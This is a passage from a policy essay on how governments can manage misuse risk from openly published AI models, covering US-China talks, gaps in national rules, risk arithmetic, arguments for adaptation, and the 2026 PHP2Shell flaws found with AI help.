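The second topic would make the channel more effective. A duty to report stolen weights, for example, could give other countries time to prepare before anyone used the weights. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

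American officials had raised hopes of something closer to control before release. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would ease one of the main difficulties of an agreement, since governments can't ban the publication of a dangerous model without a common way of recognising one. But exchanging methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

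After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how this will work.

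The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it does nothing about criminals who download a model. None of the results Bessent described would limit publication. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. This is an argument for outpacing Chinese open-weight models rather than negotiating over them.

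Public reports don't make clear whether the AI dialogue also met in November. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. At that stage, an agreement could still prevent a capability from spreading.

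The two governments also differ on who should set global rules. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, although China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A UN process could include the countries where future developers may appear, but it would have to satisfy many more governments.

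### Gaps in other countries' rules

As training gets cheaper, the rules of those other countries will matter more. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use and regulate AI. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

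On paper, the coverage is fairly broad. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, and 11 have them in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Several have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings.

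The prohibitions would also do little to stop a dangerous release. They address how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so, as Schwab and colleagues point out, enforcement has to wait until there is harm. A law against using AI to attack a hospital may help convict the attacker, but it gives the authorities no grounds to stop a developer from publishing a model that can carry out the attack.

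This matters less for now because most of the strongest models come from elsewhere. But the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere already train general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier because, according to published third-party estimates, neither has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in a California law. If training methods keep improving, a company could stay below that threshold and still build a model as capable as today's leading ones. Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of computation would not cover that model.

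Strict rules in one large market might spread without a treaty if developers found it easier to apply them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether the EU's rules will spread this way. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and give European customers more documentation. The other replies that the EU's voluntary code calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Even if the second side is right, the effect depends on developers wanting European customers, and a developer that gives its weights away may not need those customers.

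Existing treaties also leave out many countries. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, helped negotiate its convention on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. None was in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fix many of the gaps in their own laws without first agreeing on which capabilities to prohibit. For instance, a government could give its testing body the power to delay a release. They also cite researchers at the British think tank Chatham House, who expect meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. If an open-weight model caused that crisis, governments could agree to stop similar releases, but the model would still be in circulation.

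## How much a low yearly risk matters, and what defences at home can do

In Janssen and Bar-Yam's model, a region acting alone can tolerate a few imported cases because health workers end each outbreak while it is small. A country exposed to published AI models must also accept some incidents. Whether it can tolerate them depends on how much harm a single incident does and whether the risk falls over time.

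### Rate and severity

The expected loss from a type of harm is its rate multiplied by its severity:

expected loss per year = incidents per year × average loss per incident

Suppose AI causes 1,000 extra frauds a year, each costing the victim $10,000, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. An attack with a 0.1% chance per year of doing $10 billion in damage has the same expected loss but is much harder to manage. The frauds cost about the same every year, so banks and insurers can plan for them, and a government that underestimates them will soon find out. The attack would cost nothing in most years, then $10 billion at once if it happened. If it killed many people, no later spending could make up for those deaths.

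A government that relies on past incidents can also badly underestimate its expected loss. Suppose a country has 50 incidents a year, and one in every 1,000 does 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one. These rare incidents account for 91% of the expected loss, but they happen only once every 20 years on average. The country has about a 60% chance of getting through a decade without any, and an estimate based on that decade would be less than a tenth of the true expected loss.

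### How a yearly risk adds up

If the hazard rate h stays the same every year, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

A risk of 1% a year gives a 9.6% chance of at least one event over ten years and a 39% chance over fifty. A government in office for four years may reasonably consider 1% small, but a child born today faces the fifty-year risk.

The hazard may not stay constant, though. Suppose a newly published model creates a hazard of 2% a year, and defenders halve it every three years by repairing the weaknesses that the model helps attackers exploit. Over all future years, the hazard adds up to 2% × 3 / ln 2, or about 8.7%. The chance of at least one event is slightly lower, at about 8%, because the sum counts repeated events separately. The chance never rises above that level however long the country waits, and about half of it comes from the first three years.

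Now suppose that a new capability of the same kind arrives every two years, and each adds a hazard that starts at 2% a year and halves every three years. Each capability adds 8.7% in total, and one arrives every two years, so the long-run average is half of that, or about 4% a year. The hazard never dies away, even though defenders are just as good as before.

| Hazard | Chance of an event in 10 years | In 50 years |
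|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Constant at 1% a year | 9.6% | 39% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every three years | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Starts at 2%, falls towards 0.2% instead of zero | 8.6% | 16% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every three years, new capability every two years | 26% | 87% |

The fourth row describes weaknesses that nobody ever repairs, such as those in old equipment that its owners have forgotten.

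In general, the long-run average is

1.44 × starting hazard × time to halve / time between new capabilities

To bring the yearly risk in the example down to 1%, defenders would have to halve each hazard in about eight months instead of three years, or governments would have to slow new capabilities to about one every nine years. Whether AI misuse is a persistent risk therefore depends on whether defences outpace new capabilities.

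### The case for adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts much of the argument for nonproliferation. She agrees that advanced AI could help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, that some people will try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or more. But she doesn't think an indefinite effort to restrict access would work.

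Toner's main argument depends on the difference between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is the most advanced AI of the day, whatever it can do. Building it takes a huge computing cluster, so a government can watch the few developers that have one. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The cost of building AI with any such ability keeps falling, so the authorities have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

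Toner therefore proposes using the diffusion lag, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for what people know attackers will soon be able to do. Utilities could rework their security, software companies could build the newest AI into their defensive tools, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and fund drugs that work against many viruses. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as illustrations.

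Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases. They can also start preparing earlier by forecasting abilities before any model has them. Toner favours both, so her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is mostly about how long to restrict access and how much to rely on restrictions.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more worried about what restrictions would do to normal government. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call measures "extraordinary" if they act on harms that haven't happened yet, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass the usual democratic process. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. They accept modest steps such as testing before release, but warn that a government that tried to enforce nonproliferation fully would need ever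 more power over what companies and researchers may publish.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best example is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find vulnerabilities faster than any person could. Defenders adopted these tools too, and often gained more from them than attackers did because they had better access to the systems being tested. They admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading websites.

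The comparison with those tools is imperfect because most of them only find flaws, and turning a flaw into an attack still takes a skilled person. GLM-5.3 can both find the flaw and build the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to pay for it. If hospitals and taxpayers bear the cost of a model's release, its developer has less reason to hold it back.

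### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, classify defences by the stage at which they work. Avoidance makes harmful use of an AI system less likely, defence makes such use less likely to succeed and cause initial harm, and remedy limits the further damage that follows. The table gives some of their examples and adds the quantity that each type mainly reduces.

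| Type | Against deceptive emails to a company's staff | Against attacks on power grids and hospitals | Mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers | Attempts |
| Defence | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, limit access to sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair flaws, share information about attacks | Success rate |
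| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones | Backup power, plans for fast repairs, compensation | Loss per incident |

Expected loss is the number of attempts times the success rate times the loss per incident, so modest cuts to all three combine into a large one. If a country cuts each by 30%, its expected loss falls by 66%.

Adaptation also works against attacks that use foreign models. In the earlier example, safeguards on domestic models still left 1.16 incidents a year. If better defences at home halved the success rate of every remaining attempt, the total would fall to 0.58.

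### How far adaptation resembles vaccination

Like vaccination, repairing software at home protects a country without a neighbour's consent. (Some adaptation does need other countries, such as agreements to prosecute attackers.)

But attackers, unlike a virus, look for unprotected targets. Suppose 1,000 servers have the same flaw, and a criminal group has time to break into 50 of them a year. If the owners fix 900, the group can still break into 50 of the other 100. Break-ins start to fall only when fewer than 50 vulnerable servers remain. By contrast, vaccinating 900 of 1,000 people at random would prevent at least nine tenths of infections if the vaccine worked perfectly, and more if it also slowed the spread.

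The last servers to be secured are therefore especially important, and they often belong to organisations with little money for security. Kapoor and Narayanan mention schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

A software repair is also more like a flu vaccine than a measles vaccine, because it fixes one flaw and new flaws keep appearing. Unlike a vaccine, a repair to widely used software helps every country at once, but each user can leave the cost to others.

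### The PHP flaws of October 2026

All of these features appeared in the autumn of 2026 in PHP, a free programming language that about 70% of websites use. Two flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on other people's servers without a password under certain conditions.

A developer had noticed signs of one flaw two years earlier, in 2024, while repairing something else that an outside audit had found, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). If a program ran out of memory at a particular moment, PHP could treat half-finished data as valid. Nobody at the time knew how to turn this into an attack. The volunteers and contractors on the security team considered several repairs, but each would have slowed PHP down, broken existing programs or caused some other problem. The team decided by consensus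 and could not agree, so the work stalled repeatedly, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

AI then made the danger clear. On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began an audit of PHP, funded by OpenAI. Twelve days later it reported a working attack, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on 24 August. The foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority and eventually worked on it around the clock. They gave it to the largest web hosts before publishing it on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

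Defenders only just kept ahead of attackers. The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release of the patches. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that European and British cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. But Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that some attackers had tried to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October. They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

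The mass break-ins that many people feared did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives much of the credit to the early distribution of the fix, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The security specialist Adrian Sanabria wrote in late October that attackers had used the flaws against decoy servers, but that he had seen no evidence of real breaches. The public attack programs didn't seem to work.

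Two days after the October release, another flaw that let attackers run code became public, and PHP's developers did not expect to repair it until 19 November, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the updates that day covered seven critical flaws, including a part of PHP2Shell that the October repair had missed. Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported another way to carry out the original attack. Publicity had drawn more people to search the same code. The hazard fell quickly and then rose again, as in the last row of the hazard table.

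Some machines may never get the repairs. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs on 12-year-old home routers, network storage devices and company equipment. He considers these a low risk as long as nobody can reach them from the internet. Any that are reachable add to the part of the hazard that never falls to zero.

OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, saying that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model and that it had used only models available to anyone. Attackers with similar knowledge could have done the same. There is no public evidence that an open-weight model played any part in the attacks, so the case shows how defenders cope with faster discovery of flaws in general, not with the release of a particular model.

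It is still good evidence that adaptation can work across borders without a treaty. Once the repair was public, anyone in any country could install it. The repair also took 71 days, well within the current diffusion lag of three to seven months. But if that lag had started with the first signs in 2024, the repair would have come far too late.

### Why biological defences are slower

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, but biological defences usually take much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast but still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval in Britain. Factories then had to make billions of doses.

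A risk that falls slowly can add up to more than one that starts higher but falls quickly. Suppose a new software capability and a new biological capability arrive every two years. If each software capability adds a risk that starts at 2% a year and halves every six months, the total software risk averages about 0.7% a year in the long run. If each biological capability adds a risk that starts at only 0.2% a year but takes ten years to halve, the total biological risk averages about 1.4%, twice as much. A biological attack could also do far more harm.

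Defenders have other options in biology, though. An attacker still needs materials and equipment, so Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening synthetic DNA orders better and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and governments can take them before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. Stockpiling masks and monitoring for disease have the same advantages.

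Such measures still have gaps. The US government's AI Action Plan requires researchers with federal funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders carefully, according to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. This requirement doesn't cover buyers with private money or attackers who order from a foreign supplier. A contagious pathogen released abroad could reach the country through infected travellers. It would have a reproduction number, so the original epidemic model would apply to it directly.

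### Objections and replies

Critics of adaptation can argue that a diffusion lag of a few months is too short for defenders to prepare. Sometimes there may be no buffer, because a model people have already downloaded can become more capable. Goemans and colleagues explain that users can let the model work longer on each problem, connect it to better tools, or give it special data its developer never had. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on some tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A new technique of this kind could give attackers an ability before anyone has seen it in a closed model. Toner acknowledges this danger and says that catastrophe may follow if AI advances very quickly.

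Advocates of adaptation reply that a short buffer makes preparation more urgent. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, defenders should use them. AI can also speed up the defenders' work. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman describes asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, then fixed them within about an hour. But OpenAI sells these tools, and a simple personal site is far easier to repair than a hospital's network. OpenAI itself says, on the page for its cyber defence programme Daybreak, that reports of vulnerabilities protect nobody on their own. Someone still has to test a repair and get people to install it.

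Another objection is that weak institutions don't adapt even when they have time. PHP's stalled repair is a clear example. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group with limited time and resources. Between July and mid-October, the group published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps people write such reports, so it can also add to the defenders' workload. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the US government is bad at work that requires many agencies to cooperate, and think this is partly why restrictions on a few companies look attractive.

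However, institutions can improve. The PHP Foundation hired more security staff in 2026, and the security team is changing its rules so that a majority can make decisions. Adaptation also doesn't depend on any one institution. A city can protect its water supply even if the national government does nothing, whereas a single developer who stays outside an international agreement can defeat the agreement. Poorer countries are likely to find adaptation harder, but they also have the least influence over whether others publish dangerous models.

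The hardest objection to answer is that attackers need to succeed only once. Within a single attack, however, defenders need to stop only one stage, because the attacker has to get through all of them. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If defenders cut the chance at each stage to 60%, it succeeds only 8% of the time.

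But AI makes repeated attempts easy. With an 8% chance each time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts can set off alarms and help the police find the attacker, so attackers may not get 50 chances. Even so, defenders should expect some attacks to succeed. A country can accept this where the harm is limited, as when a hospital has good backups, but not where an attack could cause a pandemic. Adaptation is therefore a much better substitute for control in cybersecurity than in biology.

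### How much risk companies and governments accept

None of this determines how much risk is acceptable. Frameworks for advanced AI usually describe an unacceptable ability or outcome without stating a maximum probability. Goemans and colleagues write that developers' frameworks focus on assessing and reducing a model's risks before deployment, as do many laws. A developer typically names an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, tests each model for it, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that has it.

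OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law on advanced AI has a lower threshold for catastrophic harm, close to Casper's definition of a major event. But the law leaves developers to decide which abilities could cause such harm, and it sets no limit on how likely the harm may be. Under the European Union's voluntary code, developers likewise set their own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk.

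Regulators in other fields have been more specific. In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such accident in fifty years is about 1%. Engineers can estimate such rates from records of how often valves and pipes fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI misuse, which may explain why AI frameworks base their limits on what AI systems can do instead.

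These AI frameworks take only limited account of risk from abroad. European law covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, but under the code each developer assesses its own models, not the combined risk from all developers' models. A rival's release can also lead to weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly and stay more protective than its rival. DeepSeek's comparison with the strongest open-weight model has a similar effect.

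Britain's National Risk Register comes closer to counting all the risk, because it estimates the likelihood and impact of serious cyberattacks and terrorist attacks wherever they originate. But it is an emergency planning tool, and it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for the country or divide that level among AI developers.

A government could do this by starting from a national total. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance per year of a major attack, and models from abroad account for 0.8%. Domestic developers may then add only 0.2% between them, or 0.05% each if there are four. If models from abroad account for 1.5%, the government can't meet its limit even by banning every domestic model. It would have to improve its defences, persuade other countries to restrain their developers, or accept a higher limit.
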